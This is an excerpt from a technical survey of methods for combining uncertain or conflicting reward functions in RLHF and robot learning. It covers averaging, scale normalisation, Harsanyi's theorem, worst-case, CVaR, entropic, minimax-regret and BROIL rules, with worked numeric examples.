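Those rewards have positive probability only because the model assumes that experts sometimes make mistakes. If this expert never does, the model should give them zero probability, and the problem disappears. Choi and Kim show that the rewards under which a given policy is optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Any average of these rewards also satisfies the inequalities, so it leads to the same policy. If the expert does make mistakes, a reward that conflicts with some of the expert's actions might be the true one, so the average should include it.

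They also compared the rules in simulated grids. With the correct prior, the most probable reward lost less in all four settings where the averaging method produced a result. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and modest in the others, such as 0.77 against 0.90. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward did worse in one of the four, losing 1.63 against 0.35. An exact average cannot do worse in expectation if the model is right, so its worse results here must come from chance, from errors in sampling the posterior, or from modeling the expert as error-prone when it made no mistakes. Finding the most probable reward also takes much less computation than sampling a whole distribution. The averaging method has no results for the largest problems.

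### Putting the candidates in common units

Taking the average also requires the candidates' rewards to be on a common scale, which taking the most probable candidate does not. If we divide every reward under the pessimistic candidates by 10, the shortcut's reward under them becomes $-2$ instead of $-20$, but their rankings of all options, and of all gambles between options, stay the same. The average for the shortcut is now $0.9-0.2=+0.7$, so the agent takes it. Boutilier (2003) warned that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive in this way to how each function is written down.

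The Bradley-Terry model hides the problem by fixing the unit, but this works only if every candidate assumes equally careful raters.

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show how completely scale and probability merge. Let candidate $i$ have probability $p_i$ and lowest reward $b_i$, and let $s_i$ be the distance from its lowest reward to its highest. Write its rewards as $r_i=b_i+s_i n_i$, where $n_i$ runs from 0 to 1. Then

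$$\sum_i p_i r_i(y)=\sum_i (p_i s_i)\,n_i(y)+\sum_i p_i b_i.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so only the products $p_i s_i$ affect the choice. Fallenstein and Stiennon rescale these products to sum to 1 and call the results the candidates' loudness. In the original shortcut example, the product is 2 for the pessimistic candidates and 0.9 for the others, so the pessimistic candidates have 69% of the loudness with only 10% of the probability. The average would choose the same response if all the candidates had equal scales and the pessimistic ones had 69% of the probability.

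One response is to choose the scales by a rule. Normalising by range rescales each candidate's rewards so that its best option is worth 1 and its worst 0. Normalising by variance divides each candidate's rewards by their standard deviation across the options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* because they think it best gives every theory or person an equal say. With only two options, though, both rules make the gap between them the same size under every candidate, so the average becomes a vote weighted by probability and the shortcut wins by 90 to 10. Normalising has removed the information that made the average cautious, which is an improvement only if the size of the −20 was meaningless.

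With more than two options, an option that nobody would choose can decide between the others. Here is an invented example with two candidates.

| Candidate | Probability | Response $a$ | Response $b$ | Response $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without $c$, either normalisation selects $a$. With $c$, the first candidate's range is 11, so its preference for $a$ over $b$ shrinks to 1/11. The second's preference for $b$ stays at 1, so $b$ is selected. Normalising by range has this effect no matter how rare $c$ is. There is also no clear reason to equate the distance between best and worst rather than between best and average. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli have both called the choice arbitrary.

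Normalising by variance takes account of how common $c$ is, but the result then depends on how developers sampled the responses, just as the Borda score does. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally common in the pool of responses. If $c$ makes up 0.2% of the pool, $a$ wins, and if it makes up 0.5%, $b$ wins.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that normalising afresh for each decision can also produce cyclic preferences. Take three equally probable candidates that rank three responses $a,b,c$, then $b,c,a$, then $c,a,b$. In any choice between two responses, the normalised average follows two of the three candidates, so $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$. They prefer to normalise once, over all the decisions the agent might face, but this requires a probability for each set of options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay by someone who worked with them on the question,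 considers the search for a principled method to have failed in a certain sense. It adds that irrelevant options can influence any normalisation, except one that lets a single candidate dictate the result or passes over an option that every candidate ranks higher.

### Probabilities and population shares

The weights $p_i$ in the formula $\sum_i p_i r_i(y)$ can be either the probabilities that each candidate is right about everyone or the shares of people for whom each is right. In the grant example, the average favours mentioning the grant by 1.2, so the assistant should mention it whether 20% of students are poor or there is a 20% chance that all students value the grant as poor students do. With the training settings that led the pooled fit to favour omission by 31 to 1, an assistant trained on this average mentions the grant about 163,000 times as often as it omits it.

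Under uncertainty, the assistant will probably annoy everyone slightly, but it has a 20% chance of helping everyone a great deal. Under conflict, it is certain to annoy 80% of students and help the other 20%. More information can help settle which row is right only under uncertainty, as Fallenstein and Stiennon also note. If the company could find out which row was true of everyone before choosing its answer, its expected reward would rise from 1.2 to $0.2\times 10=2$.

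When the weights represent uncertainty, choosing the most probable candidate means acting on the likeliest hypothesis. When the weights are population shares, the same rule follows the largest group's reward function and gives everyone else's no weight, so the assistant omits the grant.

A company cannot get the 1.2 just by averaging an ordinary posterior. Such a posterior assumes one shared reward, so its candidates are not the two groups' rewards. As anonymous comparisons accumulate, it narrows around the pooled fit, which favours omission. To average over people, the company must estimate each group's reward and know each group's size.

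### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Why add people's rewards at all? The best-known argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population that faces lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy that chooses among responses at random is a lottery in this sense. The theorem has three conditions:

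1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking for each person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a sum of the individuals' utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking. The third condition implies that two lotteries are equally good if they give everyone the same utilities, so overall value can depend only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the first two conditions place the value of the result exactly halfway between theirs, both for each person and overall. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. A function of the individual utilities that always preserves these averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights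 can be positive because the third condition counts any change that helps one person and harms nobody as an improvement.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, and doubling someone's weight is the same as doubling their scale, so the loudness problem applies to people as it did to candidates. Counting every student equally is therefore a further assumption. Shirali and colleagues also derive weighted sums, but from the unknown zero points of people's rewards.

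Critics have attacked all three conditions and the interpretation of the result. In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned whether the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. If one indivisible good could go to either of two people and both outcomes are equally good, then under the theory a coin toss is no better than giving the good to the first person, even though the toss gives the second person a chance. A defender can reply that if having a chance matters to people, it belongs in the description of the outcome and in their utilities.

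The third condition becomes questionable when lotteries hide inequality. Suppose a policy makes one of two people very well off and the other very badly off, and a coin decides which. If each person is indifferent between this policy and a guaranteed middling result for both, the theorem treats the two options as equally good, even though the policy is sure to produce inequality. People may also agree on a lottery only because they hold different false beliefs about it. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that individuals are the final authority on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

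Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that its sum is a sum of well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose among lotteries. Suppose a cautious person with well-being $w$ chooses as though maximising $\sqrt{w}$. Harsanyi's sum then counts a rise in well-being from 0 to 1 the same as a rise from 1 to 4. Greaves replies that nobody had a precise measure of well-being before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to propose one, and the dispute is largely about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead strengthen the theorem's assumptions until they support a utilitarian conclusion.

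The gap is wider for reward models. Bradley-Terry rewards come from how consistently raters choose between two definite responses, never between lotteries. Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions would need a separate reason to think that a reward model's numbers are the utilities in the theorem. The 1.2 for the grant depends on assuming that they are.

### When two sources disagree about one person

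Evidence about a single person can also conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. One algorithm learns her preferences from her words and another from her choices, and they reach confident but conflicting conclusions. At least one must rest on a wrong assumption. Alice may say she wants toast to impress her friends, or she may choose cake because she gives in to temptation.

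The textbook method uses Bayes' rule to multiply the two likelihoods. The paper's flight-booking example shows what can go wrong. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which an algorithm records as −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Each of the four available flights is best for some range of trade-offs between price and duration.

| Duration | Price in dollars | Best if an hour matters this many times as much as a dollar |
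|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 | less than 0.25 |
| 5 hours | 2 | 0.25 to 1.33 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 1.33 to 3 |
| 1 hour | 9 | more than 3 |

If both records are noisy measurements of one true pair of weights, with bell-shaped errors of equal size and no strong prior, the posterior is centred halfway between them, at −5 and −5. Its width depends only on the assumed size of the errors, not on how far apart the records are. If the assumed errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the assistant becomes almost certain that an hour matters as much as a dollar, although neither source suggested this, and it books the five-hour flight. Each record would then be 40 standard deviations from the answer, which is a clear sign that the model is wrong.

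Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the distribution to cover all the intermediate trade-offs, so that the assistant has a reason to ask Alice before it books. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviour instead of averaging weights. It simulates one agent following each reward, combines their behaviour in a random proportion, and infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of rewards, each of which leads to behaviour between that of the two originals. Following any of these rewards is no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two originals. The basic version is not guaranteed to cover every intermediate trade-off when the sources conflict on several features, as they do over price and time. A variant provides that guarantee by also mixing the sources feature by feature.

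The experiments used a small simulated kitchen and a planner that avoids actions that would rule out good results under other candidate rewards. One source strongly rewarded cake, the other strongly rewarded toast, and both mildly rewarded pasta. Cake and toast both start from dough, while pasta needs the flour directly. The agent got less done under methods that gave more protection against error. Adding the two rewards left a single candidate, so the agent had no other options to preserve and made cake or toast. With the basic method, it made dough and stopped, which kept both options open. With the variant, it left the flour unused, since both strong rewards might be mistakes and the person might want pasta.

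Scale mattered here too, since adding the rewards always produced toast when the reward for toast was 1 and the reward for cake was anywhere from 0.01 to 0.7. The two behaviour-based methods stopped at dough more reliably than the alternatives, although they sometimes did nothing. The experiments used a toy kitchen and did not include an agent that could ask questions, which is where the spread would be most useful. An assistant that had to book Alice's flight at once, and had only to maximise expected reward, could replace the whole distribution with its average.

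## Rules that penalise uncertainty

Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score a response 1 and the other two score it −2, for an average of 0.4. A different response might get 0.4 from all ten. Training on the average treats the two responses alike, although the first would be bad if the two dissenting models were right. Conservative rules score the first response below 0.4. The usual argument for them is that training optimises for high scores, so it tends to find responses that some of the models overrate.

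### Inverse reward design and the worst case

The simplest conservative rule scores a response by the lowest reward that any candidate gives it, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$, which is −2 in this ensemble. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to protect robots from mistakes in hand-written rewards. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that must cross a map to a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she gives those a weight and leaves out lava. A robot that maximises her reward will drive through any lava on the shortest path.

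Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\tilde w$ the weights that she wrote. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the map she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{\,k\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses on that map when it follows $\tilde w$, and $k$ is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior over $w$. Alice's map has no lava, so every weight on lava explains her choice equally well, and the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior.

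The robot draws a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and looks for the path with the best worst case. It can apply the minimum to the whole path $\xi$ or to each step $s_t$:

$$\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\xi}\,\sum_t \min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains. One candidate reward function scores them +5 and −5, and another scores them −5 and +5. The path totals 0 under each candidate, so the first formula gives 0. The second gives −10, which neither candidate gives. Unlike the first formula, though, the second assigns a fixed reward to every step, so ordinary planning methods can use it. Agents using the second formula also avoided lava more reliably in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the second formula needs only one pessimistic sample for each terrain, whereas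 the first needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all the dangerous terrains.

Ranking options by their worst case, unlike ranking them by their average, depends on each candidate's zero point. If every candidate scores one option 0, the robot will take that option unless every candidate scores another option higher. The choice of zero point therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points, and setting the robot's average behaviour on Alice's map to 0 worked best. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Taking the worst case over a reward ensemble raises the same problem.

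In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that planned for the worst case entered it much less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had to work from 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of observing its terrain type directly. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the types she knew, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

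The paper also notes the rule's main drawback, which is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) makes the similar point that an autonomous car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. A designer can adjust how cautious the worst-case rule is only by choosing which candidates to include. If an eleventh reward model scored the response −10, the response's overall score would fall to −10 regardless of the other ten scores.

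### Quantiles and tail averages

A lower quantile allows the developer to disregard the least favourable candidates. In finance it goes by the name value at risk:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[r]=\sup\{v: P(r\ge v)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The score is the highest value that the reward reaches with probability at least $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rule more cautious. In the ensemble, where each model has a probability of 10%, the score is 1 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.8 and −2 for any larger $\alpha$.

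The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. With $\alpha=0.75$, the response would still score 1 if the two dissenting models gave it −2,000. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. A rule based only on the 70% quantile ranks the second option higher, because 1.99 is less than 2.

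Quantiles are also hard to optimise over whole policies. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied this problem for agents that act over many steps in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability, so it does take account of how bad the tail is. In the ensemble, the worst half of the probability consists of the two models that give −2 and three that give 1, which average −0.2. At $\alpha=0$ the rule is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst case. A formula that works for any distribution is

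$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-r)\big]\Big).$$

The best $\sigma$ is the cut-off where the tail begins. For the worst half of the ensemble, that cut-off is 1, the expected shortfall below it is $0.2\times 3=0.6$, and the score is $1-0.6/0.5=-0.2$. Majumdar and Pavone report that banking regulators made the same switch in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

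CVaR does not depend on anything above the cut-off, so two responses with the same worst 5% get the same score even if one is far better in the other 95%. CVaR also needs many candidates. Risk-averse applications typically set $\alpha$ to 0.9 or more, but in an ensemble of ten equally weighted models the worst tenth is a single model, so CVaR is the same as the worst case.

### Subtracting a penalty for spread

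Another approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$. The ensemble has a variance of $0.8\times0.6^2+0.2\times2.4^2=1.44$, so the response scores −0.32 at $\lambda=0.5$. This formula is easy to compute and needs only the average and variance for each response.

However, it can select a response that no candidate prefers. The following example from Majumdar and Pavone, converted from costs to rewards, has four equally likely candidates.

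| Response | First candidate | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean | Variance | Score at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| $b$ | −2 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2.75 | 0.69 | −3.44 |

Response $a$ is better than $b$ under the first candidate and equal under the rest, but $b$ gets the higher score because $a$'s high reward under the first candidate increases the variance by more than it increases the mean. The worst case, quantiles and CVaR never give a higher score to a response that is no better under any candidate.

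The variance penalty also depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same $\lambda$ makes the rule more cautious. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes a family of rules that solves both problems by penalising only deviations below the mean. One version subtracts $c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\mu-r)^2]}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c=1$ it scores the ensemble's response −0.67, and in the table it ranks $a$ above $b$.

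A penalty based on the standard deviation can also come from a worst case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features $h$. Suppose the true weights differ from the fitted ones by some vector $\Delta$ with $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\le B$, where $\Sigma$ describes how features vary among the starting model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the true reward is then at least

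$$\hat r-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

The second square root has the same form as the standard deviation from a Bayesian last layer, with $\Sigma$ in place of $H$. It is large for responses whose features are unusual for the starting model. The paper then measures $h$ from a reference point typical of that model's responses, because otherwise even an ordinary response could get a large penalty just because its $h$ is far from zero.

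### An adversary who pays

The worst case and CVaR can both be seen as the average reward after an adversary has changed the candidates' probabilities to make that average as low as possible. The adversary may put all the probability on the lowest candidate in the worst case, but under CVaR it may multiply any candidate's probability by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the combined probability of the two dissenting models can rise from 20% to 40%, and the average becomes $0.4\times(-2)+0.6\times1=-0.2$, as before.

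Hahami and colleagues let the adversary choose any distribution $Q$ in place of the posterior $p$, but charge for the change. The price is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$, and it counts in the response's favour:

$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define the distribution

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}.$$

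Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting the result turns the expression in braces into

$$-\beta\log C+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $Q$, and the second is at its minimum, zero, when $Q=Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, which shifts probability toward low rewards, and the response's score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

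This is the entropic rule. A lower $\beta$ makes it more cautious, and several of the earlier rules are special cases:

- As $\beta$ grows, any change to the posterior becomes too expensive, and the score approaches the mean.
- As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, and the score approaches the worst case.
- If the posterior is a bell curve, $\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ is exactly $-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. The score is then $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

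For other posteriors, the variance penalty is only the first term of a series, and the next term depends on how skewed the distribution is. The ensemble is skewed, so the two formulas can give it quite different scores.

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low models | Entropic score | Variance form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 83% | −0.57 | −0.32 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −2.48 |

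At $\beta=1$ the variance form is too lenient, because it treats the spread as symmetric when the large deviations are all below the mean. At $\beta=0.25$ it is too harsh, and its score of −2.48 is lower than that of any model in the ensemble. The entropic score cannot fall below the lowest member's score. At the same $\beta$, the adversary puts almost all the weight on −2, but the penalty for doing so adds about 0.40, which gives a score of −1.60.

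Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because the higher terms are hard to estimate from only a few members. They also suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty on the policy, so the developer doesn't have to tune $\lambda$, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Combining these suggestions is risky when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, the ensemble's response scores −6.8 under the variance form and −1.84 under the exact formula.

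The entropic rule prefers one response to another only if it is better under at least one candidate. But the ranking depends on the unit of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The effect of a developer's chosen $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards that the Bradley-Terry fit produced.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a rule closely related to the entropic rule, $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$. With $\lambda=1/\beta$, it ranks responses exactly as the entropic rule does, but the gaps between scores differ, so it trains a different policy. Adding a constant to every reward rescales the gaps under Dorka's rule, while the logarithm in the entropic rule keeps them the same. Dorka's distribution describes variation in people's ratings rather than doubt about one true reward.

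### Why one Bayesian derivation rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that raises the score of an uncertain response. They imagine that a response succeeds with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. If the reward is uncertain, the overall probability of success is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the posterior. Combining this with the starting policy through Bayes' theorem gives an effective reward of

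$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution this is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so variance now raises the value instead of lowering it. For the ensemble at $\beta=1$ it is 0.79, compared with a mean of 0.4. This happens because $e^{r/\beta}$ curves upward, so a rise in reward adds more to the probability of success than an equal fall takes away.

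The formulas differ in how they average the models' effects on the trained policy. At $\beta=1$, and before rescaling, training on any one of the eight favourable models would multiply the response's starting probability by 2.72, and training on either of the other two would multiply it by 0.14. The Bayesian formula uses the ordinary average of these ten factors, 2.20. Training on the mean reward uses their geometric mean, 1.49. The entropic rule uses their harmonic mean, 0.56, which depends mostly on the smallest factors.

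Maximising expected return leads to the plain average, with no bonus or penalty for spread. The bonus comes from the decision to treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as a probability of success and average that instead of the reward, not from Bayes' theorem alone. Likewise, the penalty comes from the decision to plan against an adversary. The rating data do not determine which decision is appropriate.

### Scoring responses and scoring policies

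A developer can apply most of these formulas to the scores of a single response. This gives one number per response, which ordinary RLHF training can use without any other change. Alternatively, the developer can calculate a policy's return across all prompts under each candidate and then apply the formula to those returns.

Averaging over the candidate reward functions leads to the same policy whether it is applied to each response or to the policy as a whole, but this is generally not true of conservative rules. Suppose a policy answers two prompts equally often, and each prompt has a safe response worth 0 and a bold one. One candidate scores the two bold responses 3 and −1, and the other scores them −1 and 3. Taking the worst case for each response gives both bold responses −1, so the policy avoids them. Taking the worst case for the whole policy favours always giving the bold response,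 because the same candidate then scores both prompts and the average return is 1 under either candidate.

When the developer scores the whole policy, no response has a conservative reward of its own, because whether it is a good response depends on what the policy does elsewhere. With a KL penalty, the policy with the best worst case, or the best CVaR, maximises the return under some weighted average of the candidate reward functions. But the developer can find the weights only by solving the whole problem, and the weights can change if the mix of prompts changes.

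*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also acts on the policy, but does so by limiting how far it may move from the starting policy. Changing a response's probability uses up more of this limit when the response's reward is more uncertain. The policy can therefore move freely toward responses whose high rewards are well established, but has little room to raise or lower the probability of responses that the reward models disagree about.

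Judging a plan by its CVaR can give inconsistent results when an agent acts over many steps. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose CVaR is unacceptable at the outset but would be acceptable in every situation that could arise after the first step. They recommend applying the rule one step at a time, working backward from the end. This removes the inconsistency, but they admit the resulting number is harder to interpret.

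### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same candidate. Write $\rho(\pi,r)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The rule selects

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{r}\,\Big(\max_{\pi'}\rho(\pi',r)-\rho(\pi,r)\Big).$$

The expression in large brackets is the policy's regret under $r$. If the selected policy has a maximum regret of $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any candidate. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They prefer it to the worst-case rule, which they consider too conservative. Here is an invented example with two candidates.

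| Response | First candidate | Second candidate | Lowest reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The worst-case rule selects $b$, which gains 1 under the first candidate but loses 9 under the second. Minimax regret selects $a$. Subtracting 10 from both of the second candidate's rewards would make the worst-case rule select $a$ too, but would not change any regret. Minimax regret therefore does not depend on the candidates' zero points, but it does depend on their scales.

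The only way to make the rule more or less cautious is to change the set of candidates. Adding a response can also change which response the rule selects, even if it does not select the new one. Suppose we add a response $c$, worth 12 under the first candidate and −20 under the second. The maximum regrets of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are then 12, 11 and 30, so the rule selects $b$ instead of $a$.

These results assume that the policy always gives the same response. With only $a$ and $b$ available, a policy that gives $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ 10% of the time has a regret of 0.9 under both candidates, which is better than always giving $a$. No fixed reward for each response would make this mixture strictly better than both $a$ and $b$, because the mixture's return lies between theirs.

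With a short list of candidates, finding the best policy is a routine calculation. Regan and Boutilier studied the harder case where each reward can lie anywhere in an interval. The number of extreme combinations then grows exponentially, and their exact method was feasible only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) calls the general problem intractable and proposes a faster search. More recent work applies the same criterion when the environment is uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) allows the candidates to differ in the effects of actions as well as in reward, and *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a version with uncertain dynamics is NP-hard even in very restricted cases.

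Regan and Boutilier used regret mainly to decide what to ask a person. Their program found the policy with the least maximum regret, identified the uncertain reward that mattered most to that policy or to its strongest alternative, and asked whether this reward was above the middle of its interval. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then the intervals still had 68% of their original total length, because most of the unknown rewards did not affect the choice of policy. In a simulation of allocating computing resources, the program asked about only 12% of the possible situations and actions, while a program that planned for the worst case asked about 68%.

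### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

A developer may want protection against bad outcomes without giving up too much on average. Brown and colleagues proposed Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which maximises a mixture of the average and the CVaR of a policy's return:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big].$$

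Here $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior. The parameter $\alpha$ sets where the tail begins, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the tail gets. At $\lambda=1$ the objective is the ordinary average, and at $\lambda=0$ it is CVaR alone.

For a problem with a limited number of states and actions, this is a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted by $\gamma$. The policy's return under a sampled reward $R_i$ is then the linear expression $R_i^\top u$. With $p_i$ as the probability of $R_i$, the programme is

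$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\lambda\sum_i p_iR_i^\top u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_iz_i\Big)$$

subject to

$$z_i\ge\sigma-R_i^\top u,\qquad z_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_a(I-\gamma P_a^\top)u^a=p_0,\qquad u\ge0.$$

Each $z_i$ measures how far the return under $R_i$ falls short of the cut-off $\sigma$. (The paper's appendix mistakenly has a plus sign instead of a minus sign before the last sum.) The equation with $p_0$ ensures that the visits are possible by requiring the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there.

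A second version measures the policy's performance relative to a human demonstrator's. It replaces $R_i^\top u$ with $R_i^\top(u-u_E)$, where $u_E$ describes the demonstrator's behaviour. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, although the policy may do better than the demonstrator. A constant added to all of one candidate's rewards cancels out because the formula subtracts one return from another.

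Brown and colleagues first tested the method on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an ageing machine alone is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They sampled 2,000 possible sets of costs and used $\alpha=0.99$. The policy never replaced parts with $\lambda=1$, while with $\lambda=0$ it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in the two middle stages of wear. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved the worst outcomes for a small loss in the average.

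In the second test, a demonstrator crossed white squares to reach an exit and never entered the red ones. This suggests that red is worse than white but doesn't show by how much. At $\lambda=0$, the baseline version avoided red squares, while the version without a baseline took a shortcut through one. The shortcut was a reasonable precaution because the demonstration did not rule out a penalty for white squares, which would add up over a long detour. This possibility matters less in the baseline version, since the demonstrator would have incurred the penalty for white squares too.

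Both versions outperformed two earlier algorithms in average return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues measured these over the same posterior that BROIL uses, so the result shows that the optimisation works but doesn't show that the posterior was right. The calculation takes about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares.

The linear programme requires a list of all states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm runs the current policy, scores its behaviour under every candidate and finds the cut-off $\sigma$. It then adjusts the policy to do better under a weighted mixture of the candidates. A candidate with probability $p_i$ gets a weight of $p_i\lambda$ if its return is above the cut-off, and

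$$p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

if its return is at or below it. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.9$, candidates in the tail count eleven times as much as the others, relative to their probabilities.

In one task, a simulated robot could cross a grey region that was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot went straight through the region at high values of $\lambda$ and almost entirely avoided it at low values. The policy trained with $\lambda=0$ had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda=0.2$. An exact solution could not have a worse CVaR at $\lambda=0$, so the training must have caused this result. The researchers suspect that training becomes unstable when candidates suddenly enter or leave the tail. They also tried the entropic rule, which changes smoothly, but got similar results.

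They then tested robots that had to learn the reward from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The alternative in this table trains on the average reward under the same kind of posterior.

| Task and measure | BROIL | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting litter: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Collecting litter: steps in the forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reaching a target: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
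| Reaching a target: steps in a possibly harmful area | 1.7 | 13.5 |

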